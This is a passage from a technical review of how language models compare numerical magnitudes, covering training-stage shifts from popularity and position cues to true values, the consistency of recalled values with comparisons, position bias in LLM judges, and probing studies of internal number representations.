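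Popularity usually mattered most at first, then position, and finally the true values. After OLMo-2 32B had been trained on 9 billion tokens, popularity was the most important predictor in 15 of the 18 tasks. Later in training, position often became the most important. At 84 billion tokens, for example, the model named whichever person was listed second, even when the order was reversed, for 72.5% of the pairs in the birth-year task. Some tasks lacked one of the stages, but the order of the stages was mostly the same.

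The smaller models never reached the stage at which the true values mattered most. For the areas of countries, the results were:

| Model | Accuracy at the end of the main training stage | Tokens read when true values took over |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 60.9% | Never |
| OLMo-2 7B | 64.7% | Never |
| OLMo-2 13B | 74.4% | About 1 trillion |
| OLMo-2 32B | 84.5% | About 400 billion |

Position had little influence on the 32B model's final answers about area. The model named the correct country in both orders for 78.1% of pairs and the wrong country in both orders for 9.1%, while its answer depended on the order for the remaining 12.8%. Since about half of the order-dependent answers are wrong, more than half of the model's errors come from pairs it got wrong in both orders. Popularity or a wrong value could explain these stable errors, but a constant position bias can't.

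To test whether popularity causes a model's choices or is only correlated with them, Chan and colleagues trained their own small models, with 163 million parameters, and changed the training text. When they selected text that mentioned all countries about equally often, the early popularity stage became much weaker. When the example comparisons they added to the text also used all countries equally often, that stage nearly disappeared and the true values became important sooner.

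The proportion of these examples in the training text also mattered. At 0.01% or less, the models settled into a position bias. At 0.1%, they went through all three stages. At 1%, they moved directly from relying on popularity to relying on the true values.

### What reaching the true values means

Chan and colleagues call the final stage the "correct algorithm". Their evidence is that the log ratio of the true values predicts a model's choices. This doesn't show whether the model compares exact numbers or noisy magnitudes, because either way it would usually name the country that the log ratio predicts.

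The measure of importance makes these cases even harder to tell apart, because it counts only how often the regression predicts the model's choice correctly, not how strongly the model prefers that choice. If the true values were the only predictor, the regression would always predict that the model names the larger country, whether it used the log ratio, the absolute difference or the difference in ranks. The size of the gap affects a prediction only when popularity or position favors the smaller country.

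Their choice of the log ratio is also not evidence that models are sensitive to ratios, because they do not report how well the absolute difference did in its place. They tried many other predictors in preliminary tests, including the two raw values, which together can represent the absolute difference. The combination of popularity, position and log ratio fitted best.

The small models may not have learned any areas. The example sentences in their training text named the larger of two countries but gave neither country's area, and the models could not learn to make the comparisons from the natural text alone. They could therefore have learned from the examples an order without distances, like the aliens' preferences.

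Chan and colleagues trained one model on examples that left out 20% of the country pairs (4,644 pairs). By the end of training, the true values predicted its choices on these pairs about as well as on the others. The model must therefore have learned more than a list of answers. It had stored something about each country, either a rank or a magnitude, that it could use in a new comparison.

### How popularity alone produces a distance effect

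The logarithm of a country's number of mentions in OLMo-2's training data has a correlation of 0.62 with the logarithm of its area. This correlation is enough for a model with no information about area to show a distance effect.

Suppose the model always names the country with more mentions. Let g be the gap between the two countries' log areas, measured in standard deviations across all countries, and let r be the correlation. If the logarithms of area and mentions follow a joint normal distribution, the larger country will on average be ahead in log mentions by r × g standard deviations. The gap in mentions varies around this average with a standard deviation of √(2(1 − r²)). The model is right whenever the larger country is ahead, which gives

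P(correct) = Φ( rg / √(2(1 − r²)) )

With r at 0.62, the bottom of the fraction is 1.11, so the formula becomes Φ(0.56g). The standardized areas that Chan and colleagues give for France and Germany suggest that one standard deviation is a ratio of roughly 20, which makes it possible to convert the gaps into approximate ratios:

| Gap in log area (standard deviations) | Approximate ratio of areas | Accuracy from popularity alone |
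|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2 | 56% |
| 1 | 20 | 71% |
| 3 | 8,000 | 95% |

This curve has the same form as the one for noisy magnitudes, because both formulas apply Φ to the log ratio multiplied by a constant. A country's popularity behaves like a very noisy measurement of its area. A good fit to the noise formula is therefore evidence that a model represents area only if researchers have ruled out popularity as the explanation.

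Popularity can also create a distance effect when a model compares many of the pairs by their exact areas. If it does this for half of the pairs at each gap and relies on popularity for the rest, it will be right 78%, 86% and 98% of the time at the gaps in the table, and the rise will come entirely from the pairs it compares by popularity.

Always choosing the more popular country would give the right answer for about 71% of all pairs of countries, by the formula ½ + arcsin(r)/π. OLMo-2 1B and 7B finished below this accuracy, and the 13B model finished only slightly above it. An accuracy of 65% or 70% on such questions therefore doesn't show that a model knows anything about area.

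### Which studies control for popularity

One control is to ask both which item is larger and which is smaller. A model that always names the more popular country would be right only 44%, 29% and 5% of the time at the three gaps when asked for the smaller country. Its average accuracy over the two questions would be 50% at every gap, so the average would show no distance effect.

This control fails if the model infers that popular countries are large. Such a model would name the less popular country when asked for the smaller one, so it would show the same distance effect for both questions. Early in training, popularity was the most important predictor for OLMo-2 32B in eight of the nine tasks that asked for the smaller value. Chan and colleagues take this as a sign that the model simply preferred popular names. But a predictor's importance doesn't show whether the model chose the more or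 the less popular name, so popularity could also be an important predictor for a model that inferred size from it.

Shaki and colleagues asked about both "bigger" and "smaller", and they matched the names for frequency in two of their three sets. The popularity of the names is therefore unlikely to explain the distance effect in those two sets, but the sets contained only 25 pairs of animals and the researchers tested only one model.

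Russin and colleagues left out countries and cities with few views on English Wikipedia but did not match the remaining items for popularity. Their questions about real items always asked whether the first item was larger, so a model could produce the usual distance effect by answering "true" whenever the first item was more popular. The 82 combinations in which accuracy rose with distance are therefore at least partly consistent with a popularity shortcut. Their experiments with newly learned rankings avoid this problem because the items had no popularity that matched their rank, but those rankings had no magnitudes.

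Chan and colleagues included popularity and the true values in the same regression, and showed that the true values predicted the larger models' choices beyond what popularity explained. They did not report how accuracy changed with the gap in area among countries of similar popularity. They did group pairs by popularity for their small models, and found that even late in training, these models were more accurate when the correct country was the more popular one. Lehmann and colleagues, who also had the recalled values for each entity, used a balanced set of pairs to separate popularity from knowledge.

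## Whether comparisons agree with recalled values and survive an order swap

If a model compares two rivers by recalling their lengths, the lengths it states when asked should predict which river it says is longer. Checking this is the most direct behavioural test of whether the model recalls and then compares, because it works even when the stated lengths are wrong.

The same should hold if a model has one rough magnitude for each river and uses it both to write a number and to make comparisons. Disagreement therefore counts against any account in which each entity has one fixed value, whether a number or a magnitude.

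### Ten attributes and ten models

Lehmann and colleagues took their entities from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and chose those with the most page views. They also recorded how often the more popular entity in a pair was the larger one.

| Attribute | Entities | Pairs in which the more popular entity is larger |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic number | 118 | 24% |
| Building height | 1,000 | 50% |
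| City population | 1,000 | 63% |
| Country population | 196 | 68% |
| Mountain elevation | 997 | 56% |
| Heat of peppers | 45 | 61% |
| Social media followers | 999 | 58% |
| River length | 999 | 61% |
| Stadium capacity | 999 | 65% |
| University enrolment | 1,000 | 61% |

Atomic numbers are the exception because the most famous elements, such as hydrogen and carbon, have low numbers. They could therefore be used to test the popularity explanation. A model that always named the more popular entity would show a distance effect for stadiums but a reversed one for elements.

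The researchers sorted the entities by value, split the list in half, and paired each entity with one random partner from each half to get both close and distant pairs. They asked about each pair in 12 ways, using three wordings that asked which entity was larger and three that asked which was smaller, each with the entities in both orders. For countries, this made 392 pairs and 4,704 questions per model. The ten models came from the Llama 3, OLMo 2, Qwen3 and Mistral families and had between 1 and 32 billion parameters.

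Lehmann and colleagues calculated internal consistency, the accuracy of the pairwise answers, and numerical accuracy, which is the share of pairs that the model's recalled values put in the correct order. If the model strictly recalled both values and then compared them, internal consistency would be 100% and the two accuracies would be equal.

### Recalled values do better than direct answers

In every model, recalled values gave the correct order for a pair (numerical accuracy) substantially more often than direct comparison did (pairwise accuracy). The smallest models' direct answers were barely better than guessing. Pairwise accuracy rose with model size, but numerical accuracy did not always do so. Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B had higher numerical accuracy than some much larger models but lower pairwise accuracy.

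Some details of the method exaggerate the difference. For each entity, the researchers kept the model's most confident number from three wordings, but they counted every wording of the comparison towards pairwise accuracy. They also dropped questions without a usable answer. Llama3-8B failed to give a usable number 11.4% of the time on average, and 47.6% of the time for one attribute. If it failed mostly on obscure entities, dropping those questions inflated its numerical accuracy relative to other models'.

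For cities, the researchers asked for the population "including its metropolitan area" when they wanted a number, but asked only which city had the larger population when they wanted a comparison. Paris has a larger metropolitan population than Madrid but fewer people within its city limits. A model could therefore answer both questions correctly and still count as inconsistent. This problem affects only one of the ten attributes.

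Internal consistency is also hard to interpret by itself, because two unrelated methods will often agree if both are usually right. Suppose a model's recalled values give the right order for 85% of pairs, its direct answers are right for 70%, and the errors are unrelated. Both will be right for 59.5% of pairs and both wrong for 4.5%, so internal consistency will be 64% even if the model never uses its recalled values to compare.

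To check whether something else predicted the answers better, Lehmann and colleagues fitted a regression that used only three surface cues: which entity was more popular, which came first, and which had a name more closely associated with words such as "longest" or "tallest". They estimated this last cue, co-occurrence, from word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that reflect how words are used together in text.

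Averaged over the attributes, the regression correctly predicted between 59% and 70% of a model's answers. For the two models with 1 billion parameters, it predicted about 60%, more than the recalled values did, so their internal consistency must have been below about 60%. In the largest models, the recalled values predicted the answers better than the cues did.

### Separating the cues from knowledge

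To separate popularity and the other cues from knowledge, the researchers built a balanced subset of the questions. They gave each question four yes-or-no labels:

- whether the larger entity was the more popular one;
- whether it came first;
- whether it had the stronger association with words for "large";
- whether the recalled values were in the right order.

These labels have 16 possible combinations, and the researchers kept the same number of questions for each. Popularity therefore favoured the right answer in exactly half of the questions, whatever the other labels were.

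They then calculated a risk ratio for each label, which is the model's accuracy when the label favours the correct answer divided by its accuracy when the label doesn't. A ratio of 1 means the label has no effect.

| What favours the correct answer | Risk ratio |
|---|---|
| Order | Highest of the three cues in every model; almost 2 in Qwen3-1.7B |
| Popularity | About 1.1 to 1.25 |
| Co-occurrence | About 1.05 to 1.15 |
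| Recalled values | Around 1.5 in the largest models |

A ratio of 1.5 for recalled values is far from what strict recall-then-compare predicts, which is 100% accuracy when the recalled values are in the right order and 0% when they are not. The ratio could mean, for instance, that a model was right 60% of the time in the first case and 40% in the second, so that it followed its recalled values on only 60% of the questions in the subset.

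Lehmann and colleagues warn against comparing these ratios between models, because the same improvement gives a higher ratio when accuracy starts lower. A rise from 40% to 60% gives a ratio of 1.5, while a rise from 60% to 80% gives 1.33. Some subsets are also very small. For eight of the ten models, fewer than 100 of about 4,700 country questions remained, though thousands remained for rivers.

A more serious limitation for studying distance effects is that the researchers did not balance the gap between the true values. When a model recalls two values in the wrong order, the true values are often close, so it would do worse on these pairs however it compared them. Popularity has a similar problem because the more popular entity is more often the larger one when the gap is wide. A distance effect could therefore account for part of both ratios. The ratio for presentation order is much less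 vulnerable because the researchers asked about every pair in both orders.

### Following recalled values that are far apart

The study's main evidence about distance comes from the questions, mentioned earlier, where the recalled values and the cues conflicted. The gap between the recalled values, measured as a log ratio, was wider when a model followed those values than when it didn't. The difference was about 0.04 standard deviations at 1 billion parameters and 0.79 at 32 billion.

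If the gaps are normally distributed with the same spread in both groups, a difference of 0.79 means that each extra standard deviation in the gap multiplies the odds of following the recalled values by e^0.79, or about 2.2. A model that follows them 67% of the time at an average gap would do so 82% of the time when the gap is one standard deviation wider and 48% when it is one narrower. With a difference of 0.04, the share would change by only about one percentage point.

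This is a difference between two averages, and it leaves out the many questions where the cues and the recalled values agreed. Lehmann and colleagues do not plot inconsistency against the gap, and no such curve appears to have been published for factual attributes.

There are at least three ways to explain why larger models follow distant values more often.

If a model compares approximate magnitudes, its answers should contradict its recalled values mainly when the values are close. The larger models fit this pattern. But the account doesn't explain why direct answers are less accurate than recalled values, because a number that a model derives from a rough magnitude should be at least as rough. It would also need a separate explanation for the effects of order and popularity. The gap between values made almost no difference in the smallest models, so there is little sign that they used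 magnitudes to compare at all.

Lehmann and colleagues found that when a model followed the cues instead of its recalled values, those values were usually less accurate and varied more between wordings. They take this as support for their view that larger models choose sensibly between recalled values and cues.

If the model adds the two kinds of evidence, a larger difference in popularity should take a wider gap to outweigh. This should not happen if the model switches strategy according to the gap alone, so researchers could check for it to tell the two explanations apart. The cue regression cannot show this because it records which entity is more popular but not by how much.

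**Unreliable recall.** A model might compare exact numbers that differ from the ones it states when asked. Suppose the stated and compared values both vary around the same central value, with independent errors of about 20%. The comparison will then match the ranking of the stated values for 53% of pairs whose central values have a ratio of 1.1, 86% at a ratio of 1.5 and 99% at a ratio of 2. This explains why agreement rises with the gap between values without assuming an analog code, and why models followed the cues more often when their recalled values varied between wordings. However, random recall errors would not favour either position, so they can't explain the order effect.

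These results are consistent with approximate magnitudes but don't require them, because unreliable recall combined with surface cues could also explain all of the results. A better test would use only entities for which a model gives the same number in all three wordings. If unreliable recall explains the effect of the gap, the effect should be much smaller for these entities. Lehmann and colleagues measured how much the numbers varied but did not split their results by whether the numbers matched.

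### Reasoning before answering

Written reasoning should help a model follow recall-then-compare, since it can write down both values before comparing them. Lehmann and colleagues tested this with the three Qwen3 models, allowing up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning. Pairwise accuracy rose by 5 to 9 percentage points. Internal consistency rose by nearly as much but stayed well below 100%.

In the two larger models, reasoning made the effects of order, popularity and co-occurrence negligible in the balanced subset, so these cues are unlikely to explain most of the remaining inconsistency. Order still had a strong effect in Qwen3-1.7B.

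Three examples of the models' reasoning suggest another cause:

| Question | Values stated separately | Values in the reasoning | True values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which is lower, Mount Davis or Grand Colombier? | 2,160 m; 1,686 m | 1,482 m; 1,547 m | 979 m; 1,534 m |
| Which is milder, Dragon's Breath or Trinidad Scorpion Butch T? (Scoville units) | 1.0 million; 1.4 million | 2.5 million; 1.4 million | 2.5 million; 1.5 million |
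| Which is shorter, the Breg or the Krka? | 120 km; 76 km | 30 km; 70 km | 49 km; 73 km |

The models answered Mount Davis, Trinidad Scorpion Butch T and the Breg. All three answers are correct and match the values in the reasoning, but they count as inconsistent because the values the models stated separately, without reasoning, put each pair in the opposite order. Internal consistency might have been higher if the models had also reasoned before stating each value.

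The researchers chose these examples, so the examples don't show how common the problem is. In many other cases, the model seemed to settle on an answer before it produced any numbers, then gave numbers that justified it. Numbers that match the final answer therefore don't prove that the model reached it by comparing them. Sometimes the model skipped the reasoning, argued from general impressions or ran out of tokens. In its reasoning about the Breg and the Krka, it goes back and forth over which is longer, and relies partly on the Krka being famous for its waterfalls.

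### What happens when the order changes

Lehmann and colleagues also swapped the order of the entities in questions where the model's answer, its recalled values and the surface cues had all agreed. OLMo2-32B and Mistral-24B still named the same entity about 80% of the time. Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo2-7B more often changed their answer in the direction that position bias predicts.

These questions were probably easier than average, since everything had pointed to the same entity, so answers may be inconsistent more often across all questions. The researchers suggest that the answers that stayed the same after the order swap may include many pairs whose values are far apart, but they do not report results by gap size.

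Accuracy limits how often a model can change its answer when the order is swapped. If the answer to a pair depends on the order, the model is right in one order and wrong in the other, so the share of such pairs can be at most twice the error rate. A model with 98% accuracy on distant pairs can change its answer on at most 4% of them. If its accuracy on close pairs is 60%, it could change its answer on between 0% and 80% of them.

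A model that is nearly perfect on distant pairs must therefore be consistent on them. On close pairs, low accuracy could mean that the model changes its answer or that it names the same wrong entity both times. Russin and colleagues tested each pair in both directions, so comparing the two answers for each pair could show which happened, but accuracy averaged over the two directions cannot.

### Models that judge answers

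More evidence about order swaps comes from models that judge which of two written answers is better. Brocai and Becker's results for school texts are the clearest sign that judgments of close pairs flip more often, because the gaps between texts came from teachers rather than the models.

The earlier paper *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) found a similar pattern when GPT-4 and ChatGPT judged pairs of answers to 80 questions in both orders. GPT-4 gave conflicting verdicts for 46.3% of the questions when the answers came from ChatGPT and Vicuna-13B, but only 5.0% when they came from Vicuna-13B and the weaker Alpaca-13B. ChatGPT's rates for the same two pairs were 82.5% and 52.5%. Random verdicts would conflict half the time, or two-thirds of the time if a tie were as likely as a win for either answer, so 82.5% shows a systematic preference for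 one position.

Wang and colleagues also found that GPT-4's verdicts were sensitive to the order of the two answers when their scores differed by no more than 1 point out of 10, and fairly stable when the scores differed by at least 3. They suggest that position bias is too weak to change the verdict when the answers differ greatly in quality. The model that adds a constant bias to the evidence from the gap uses the same reasoning.

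The largest of these studies, *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024), tested 15 judges and found that they generally became more consistent as the gap in answer quality widened, with many exceptions. This finding is less informative about distance than it first appears, because part of the relationship is built into the measure. The study calculated the gap from the same verdicts, counting each inconsistent pair as a tie. By its formula, the gap equals half the difference between the share of pairs that one side consistently wins and the share that it consistently loses, so it can never be more than half the share of consistent verdicts. A gap of 0.4, for example, requires at least 80% of the verdicts to be consistent.

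Shi and colleagues provide good evidence that the conflicts are not random. When they repeated the same prompt, most judges gave the same verdict more than 85% of the time. GPT-4 did so 97% of the time on one set of questions, but its verdict stayed the same after an order swap only 82% of the time.

Newer models still have the problem, though the rates vary widely. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found inconsistency rates of 25.3% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, 44.4% for a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters and 76.2% for Llama3-8B on 1,120 pairs of answers. *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight* (2026), which uses a different kind of comparison, reports 15.0% for GPT-5.6 Terra, 19.9% for Qwen3.7-max and 34.6% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash on pairs with no counterfactual changes. These overall rates don't show whether the inconsistency is concentrated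 among close pairs.

### Cycles among close competitors

A judge's preferences can also form cycles. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether cycles are more common when the competitors are close. They chose sets of three models by their win rates on a public leaderboard, then had GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo compare the models' answers to 805 instructions. They asked about each pair in both orders and averaged the preferences.

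| Win rates of the three models | GPT-4-Turbo, near-even preferences count as ties | GPT-4-Turbo, no ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, near-even preferences count as ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51.3%, 26.5%, 14.7% | 3.98% | 0.25% | 21.37% |
| 51.3%, 26.5%, 25.6% | 5.96% | 1.24% | 22.48% |
| 29.7%, 26.5%, 14.7% | 3.98% | 0.99% | 22.86% |
| 26.5%, 25.6%, 22.1% | 8.45% | 2.86% | 20.87% |

Each percentage is the share of instructions with intransitive preferences. For GPT-4-Turbo, this share was highest when all three models were close. But the columns with ties include sets with two ties and one clear winner, which fixed values can also produce.

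The column without ties is more relevant, because fixed values cannot produce a strict cycle once position bias is removed. Strict cycles appeared in 2 of the 805 instructions for the most widely spaced set and in 23 for the closest. Random choices would have produced about 200, so GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were mostly stable even for close competitors.

Nearly all of the intransitive cases in the closest set involved position bias. All three preferences survived the order swap for 217 instructions. Counting ties, only one of these instructions produced intransitive preferences, compared with 67 of the other 588. GPT-3.5-Turbo's results showed no clear relationship with the gap. Position affected at least one of its preferences for more than 96% of the instructions, as would happen if its position bias outweighed even large differences in quality.

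With reasoning, all three preferences survived the swap for 301 instructions in the closest set, up from 217, but the number of strict cycles also rose from 23 to 47. Xu and colleagues suggest that the judge's criteria for comparison may be intransitive when answers are close. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that judging without written reasoning reduced the most extreme disagreements between the two orders, even where it increased the average disagreement.

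These results apply only partly to factual attributes such as river length. An answer can be clearer than one rival and more accurate than another, so a judge that changes criteria between comparisons might produce a cycle without making a mistake. Comparisons of river length use only one criterion. A judge also has both answers in the prompt, while a model comparing rivers has to recall their lengths. Xu and colleagues measured the gap between models, not between individual answers, so two closely matched models could still give very different answers to the same instruction.

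Position bias, however, should have the same effect in both tasks. A cycle among rivers would be easier to interpret than one among written answers, but Lehmann and colleagues' design is not suited to finding them. Each of the 999 rivers is paired with only about four others, so by chance only about ten sets of three rivers would have all their pairs in the test.

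## How numbers are arranged in the models' internal states

The analog account of comparison requires internal states that change gradually with a number's value, so that the states for 7 and 8 are more alike than those for 2 and 8. Researchers have looked for this pattern mostly by giving models written numerals rather than having them recall numerical facts. They generally find that models keep numbers in a rough order, but disagree about how the numbers are spaced and whether the models also store each number exactly.

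For the analog account to hold, the positions of numbers must be imprecise as well as gradually arranged, and the model must use those positions to compare numbers. A computer could store the logarithm of every number to ten decimal places, which would put close numbers close together, and still never make a mistake.

### The similarity of the numbers 1 to 9

Shah and colleagues were the first to search systematically inside language models for the effects seen when people compare numbers. They tested six models with 110 to 140 million parameters: BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet, GPT-2, T5 and BART. They gave each model the numbers 1 to 9 as digits, lowercase words and capitalized words, and recorded its state after each of 12 layers. Instead of reaction times, they used the cosine similarity between the states for each pair of numbers, which is 1 when the two states point in the same direction and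 falls as the angle between them grows.

| Effect | Predictor of similarity | Average R² |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | Difference between the numbers | 0.950 |
| Size | Smaller of the two numbers | 0.654 |
| Ratio | Larger number divided by the smaller | 0.789 |

The size effect was strong only for digits, with an R² of 0.842. Versions of the models about three times as large gave similar results.

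The fits for distance and size are less informative than they look. The researchers measured the distance effect by averaging the similarity of all pairs with the same difference, then fitting a straight line to the eight averages. If the numbers lay on a perfectly logarithmic line and similarity fell in proportion to distance along it, the averages would still fit a straight line with an R² of 0.99. A good fit therefore doesn't show whether the spacing is logarithmic or even.

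The size effect was measured by averaging all pairs with the same smaller number, which mixes it with the distance effect. Pairs that include 1 differ by 4.5 on average, while the only pair whose smaller number is 8 differs by 1. Numbers spaced evenly along a line have no size effect, yet their averages would still rise in a straight line.

For each model, the researchers also looked for the positions of nine points on a line that best reproduced the similarities. These positions had an average correlation of 0.56 with the numbers' logarithms. Evenly spaced points would have had a correlation of 0.95, so the positions were not close to either logarithmic or even spacing. In GPT-2, for example, 2 was too far from 1, and 9 was too far from 8.

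### Logarithmic spacing over a wider range

AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, tested how models space numbers internally, using groups of numbers around 100, 1,000, 10,000 and so on. They prompted six models to repeat a number and recorded the internal state just before the answer. They then reduced each state to a position on a line and estimated β, the factor by which the steps between groups grew. If the spacing is linear, the step from 1,000 to 10,000 is ten times the step from 100 to 1,000, so β is 10. If it is logarithmic, all the steps are equal and β is 1.

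Researchers used two methods to find the line along which numbers are arranged in the models' internal states. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the states vary most, without using the numbers' values. Partial least squares (PLS) uses the values to find a direction along which the states change with those values.

| Model | β with PCA | β with PLS |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.58 | 1.15 |
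| Pythia-2.8B | 0.54 | 4.65 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.83 | 2.62 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.05 | 14.87 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.14 | 2.00 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.33 | 1.93 |

Both PCA and PLS point to some compression. Like the PCA figures, five of the six PLS figures are well below 10, and the exception, Mistral, has a standard deviation of 8.28. AlQuabeh and colleagues, however, conclude that only PCA shows systematic compression, because PLS distorts the spacing to match the values.

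The number of digits could explain part of this pattern. A model that represented only the length of a numeral would space 100, 1,000 and 10,000 equally, as a logarithmic scale does. To check this, the researchers repeated the experiment with random letter strings of the same lengths. In Pythia and Mistral, the main direction put these strings nearly in order of length, with a rank correlation of 0.89. In Llama-3.1-8B, it ordered letter strings better than numbers (0.56 against 0.41). However, the main direction accounted for 31–60% of the variation among numbers and only 16–24% among letter strings, so length is probably not the whole explanation.

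More recent models also show compression over a range where the numbers vary less in length. *NumerosityVLM* (2026) reports results for the numbers 1 to 100 in three Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. A logarithmic curve explained about 95% of the variation in position along the main direction, compared with 70–76% for a straight line. The arrangement was much less regular in weaker models.

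### What a linear code means

*Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (Zhu, Dai and Sui, 2024) is compatible with a logarithmic number line, although it is usually cited against one. "Linearly" means that a weighted sum of the numbers in a model's internal state can predict a value, and Zhu and colleagues chose to predict the base-2 logarithm. Cacioli adds that a linear probe can succeed even on a logarithmic curve, because a short stretch of the curve is almost straight.

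Zhu and colleagues gave two Llama 2 models and Mistral-7B addition problems with numbers of 2 to 10 digits, then used a probe to predict the logarithms of the numbers from the models' internal states. The predictions correlated highly with the true logarithms at every layer. This is a weak test over such a wide range, because the number of digits alone would give an R² of about 0.99. For comparison, the researchers tried to predict a random number with the same number of digits as the real one. The probe did better on the real number, so the states held information about the number beyond its length.

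The probe was imprecise, though. At every layer, fewer than half of its predictions were within 1% of the true number. If the errors follow a normal distribution, their standard deviation is at least 0.015 on a natural log scale. A model that compared numbers using these predictions would then correctly order values 2% apart at most about 82% of the time. However, the errors may come from the probe rather than from the model's own representation of the numbers.

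### Exact codes for digits

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, argue that models represent each digit of a number separately. For each digit position, they fitted a probe that placed the values 0 to 9 around a circle, like the hours on a clock. On numbers not used for fitting, the probes got every digit right 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral-7B. A probe that placed each entire number on a single circle of 2,000 positions was right less than 1% of the time. This result doesn't rule out an approximate representation of magnitude, because the test counted only exact answers.

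A circular arrangement of digits is a poor basis for a distance effect, because it puts 0 and 9 next to each other even though they are the furthest apart in value.

Levy and Geva also had Llama 3 8B compare pairs of numbers below 1,000 that differed in only one digit:

| Digit that differs | Example | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 121, 124 | 6% |
| Tens | 121, 171 | 3% |
| Hundreds | 121, 721 | 8% |

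The model made the most errors when the hundreds digits differed. If noisy magnitudes caused the errors, it should almost never have confused numbers as different as 121 and 721. This is the clearest behavioural evidence here against a single noisy scale for written numbers. It doesn't exclude a distance effect within a digit, because Levy and Geva do not report whether comparing 121 with 221 was harder than comparing 121 with 921.

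The best evidence for exact codes comes from a different probe, which Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) applied to input embeddings in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*. Input embeddings are the fixed lists of numbers that models assign to tokens before any layer processes them. The researchers designed the probe on the assumption that the embeddings follow sine waves of different lengths as the number increases. One wave is ambiguous because it repeats, but several together can identify a number exactly, as the hands of a clock together identify the time.

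The probe recovered integers from 0 to 999 almost perfectly in most of the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models, including integers absent from its training data. As expected, it failed completely when the researchers shuffled the embeddings. Probes that predicted the value or its logarithm, then rounded to the nearest integer, were less accurate. Zhu and colleagues' low precision may therefore be due more to the type of probe they used than to the models.

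OLMo 2 32B was an exception. Its embeddings showed little of the wave pattern, yet it made errors on only 0.05% of additions. It was also the most accurate of the OLMo models that Chan and colleagues tested on the areas of countries. A model can evidently handle numbers well without the wave pattern, or with a version of it that the probe doesn't detect.

Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, tested whether input embeddings of numbers keep their precision as a model processes them, using ordinary sentences about times, medicine, cooking and arithmetic. In six models, sine-wave probes recovered the exact number more than 80% of the time at nearly every layer and more than 90% of the time at most layers. Accuracy was lowest at the first and last layers. When a model makes errors on close written numbers, it has therefore probably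 kept the numbers themselves, and the errors more likely come from how it converts or compares them.

### Numbers as strings of characters

Models also treat numerals as text, which can make distant numbers seem close. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to rate the similarity of every pair of integers from 0 to 999. They tried to predict the ratings from a numerical distance based on the log ratio and from edit distance, which is the number of characters to insert, delete or replace to turn one numeral into the other. The edit distance between 100 and 200 is 1, the same as between 100 and 101.

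Numerical distance alone explained about 61% of the variation in the ratings, edit distance alone explained 21%, and the two together explained 73%. When the researchers replaced the log-based measure with the plain difference, the combined figure fell to 57%. Marking the numerals as integers in the prompt reduced but did not remove the influence of edit distance.

The internal states of Llama-3.1-8B also reflected a mixture of numerical distance and edit distance. Readings from a probe for numerical distance correlated at 0.92 with numerical distance and 0.39 with edit distance. Some overlap between the two measures is unavoidable, because numbers that share their first digits are also close in value.

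Edit distance affected practical choices too. The researchers told the models that they needed a concentration of about 785 parts per million and offered test tubes with 685 and 791. Llama-3.1-8B chose the wrong tube in 37% of such three-digit problems and 47% of five-digit ones, compared with 0.02% and 0.41% for GPT-4o. The models had to pick the closer number rather than the larger one, so this task doesn't measure the distance effect directly. But the results suggest that studies of written numbers should control for shared digits as well as the gap between the numbers. Otherwise, errors caused by how the numerals are written could be mistaken for errors in judging magnitude, or could hide them.

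### How smooth and exact codes can coexist

These findings are compatible if a model represents each number in more than one way. An internal state is a vector with thousands of components, so one direction can represent magnitude while other directions represent the digits.

As a toy example, suppose a state has one coordinate for the base-10 logarithm of a number and two more for its units digit, placed on a circle with a radius of 1. The numbers 347 and 348 are only 0.001 apart on the logarithmic coordinate, so a little noise would hide the difference. On the circle, 7 and 8 are 0.62 apart, which is easy to distinguish. Researchers who probed these states could find both a smooth, compressed scale for magnitude and an exact code for the units digit.

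Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found a similar combination in three mid-sized models. They describe the representation as a generalized helix, like a spiral staircase where height increases with the number and the angle repeats at regular intervals. They showed through interventions that the models use this representation for addition.

Each method therefore tends to find the part of the state it is designed to find. PCA finds the direction of greatest variation, which may correspond to overall magnitude but need not hold most of the information. In the three Qwen models in *NumerosityVLM*, that direction accounted for only 27–35% of the variation. Levy and Geva allow that models may hold other number codes besides the one for digits.

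### The same order in different places

A model's number line can also change with the task. Hu and colleagues tested BERT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math with the numbers 1 to 9 in sentences about quantity, comparison, arithmetic, counting order and properties such as being odd or prime. In BERT and Qwen2.5-Math, the two models they report in detail, the similarity between states closely followed the distance and ratio between the numbers in most kinds of sentence.

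The size effect was less stable. In Qwen2.5-Math, it appeared in sentences about one number being greater than another, but not in those about one being smaller. If the model represented numbers on a fixed logarithmic line, the effect should have appeared in both.

The researchers then compared the main directions in which the states varied within each task. In Qwen2.5-Math, the main directions for one task usually explained less than 20% of the variation in another, so the model largely used different parts of the state for different tasks. But a linear transformation could map most of the arrangements onto each other, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.90. These correlations may be inflated, because each task had only 45 states and the researchers give no shuffled baseline for this measure. On a separate measure of shape, the real arrangements matched far better than ones with shuffled numbers.

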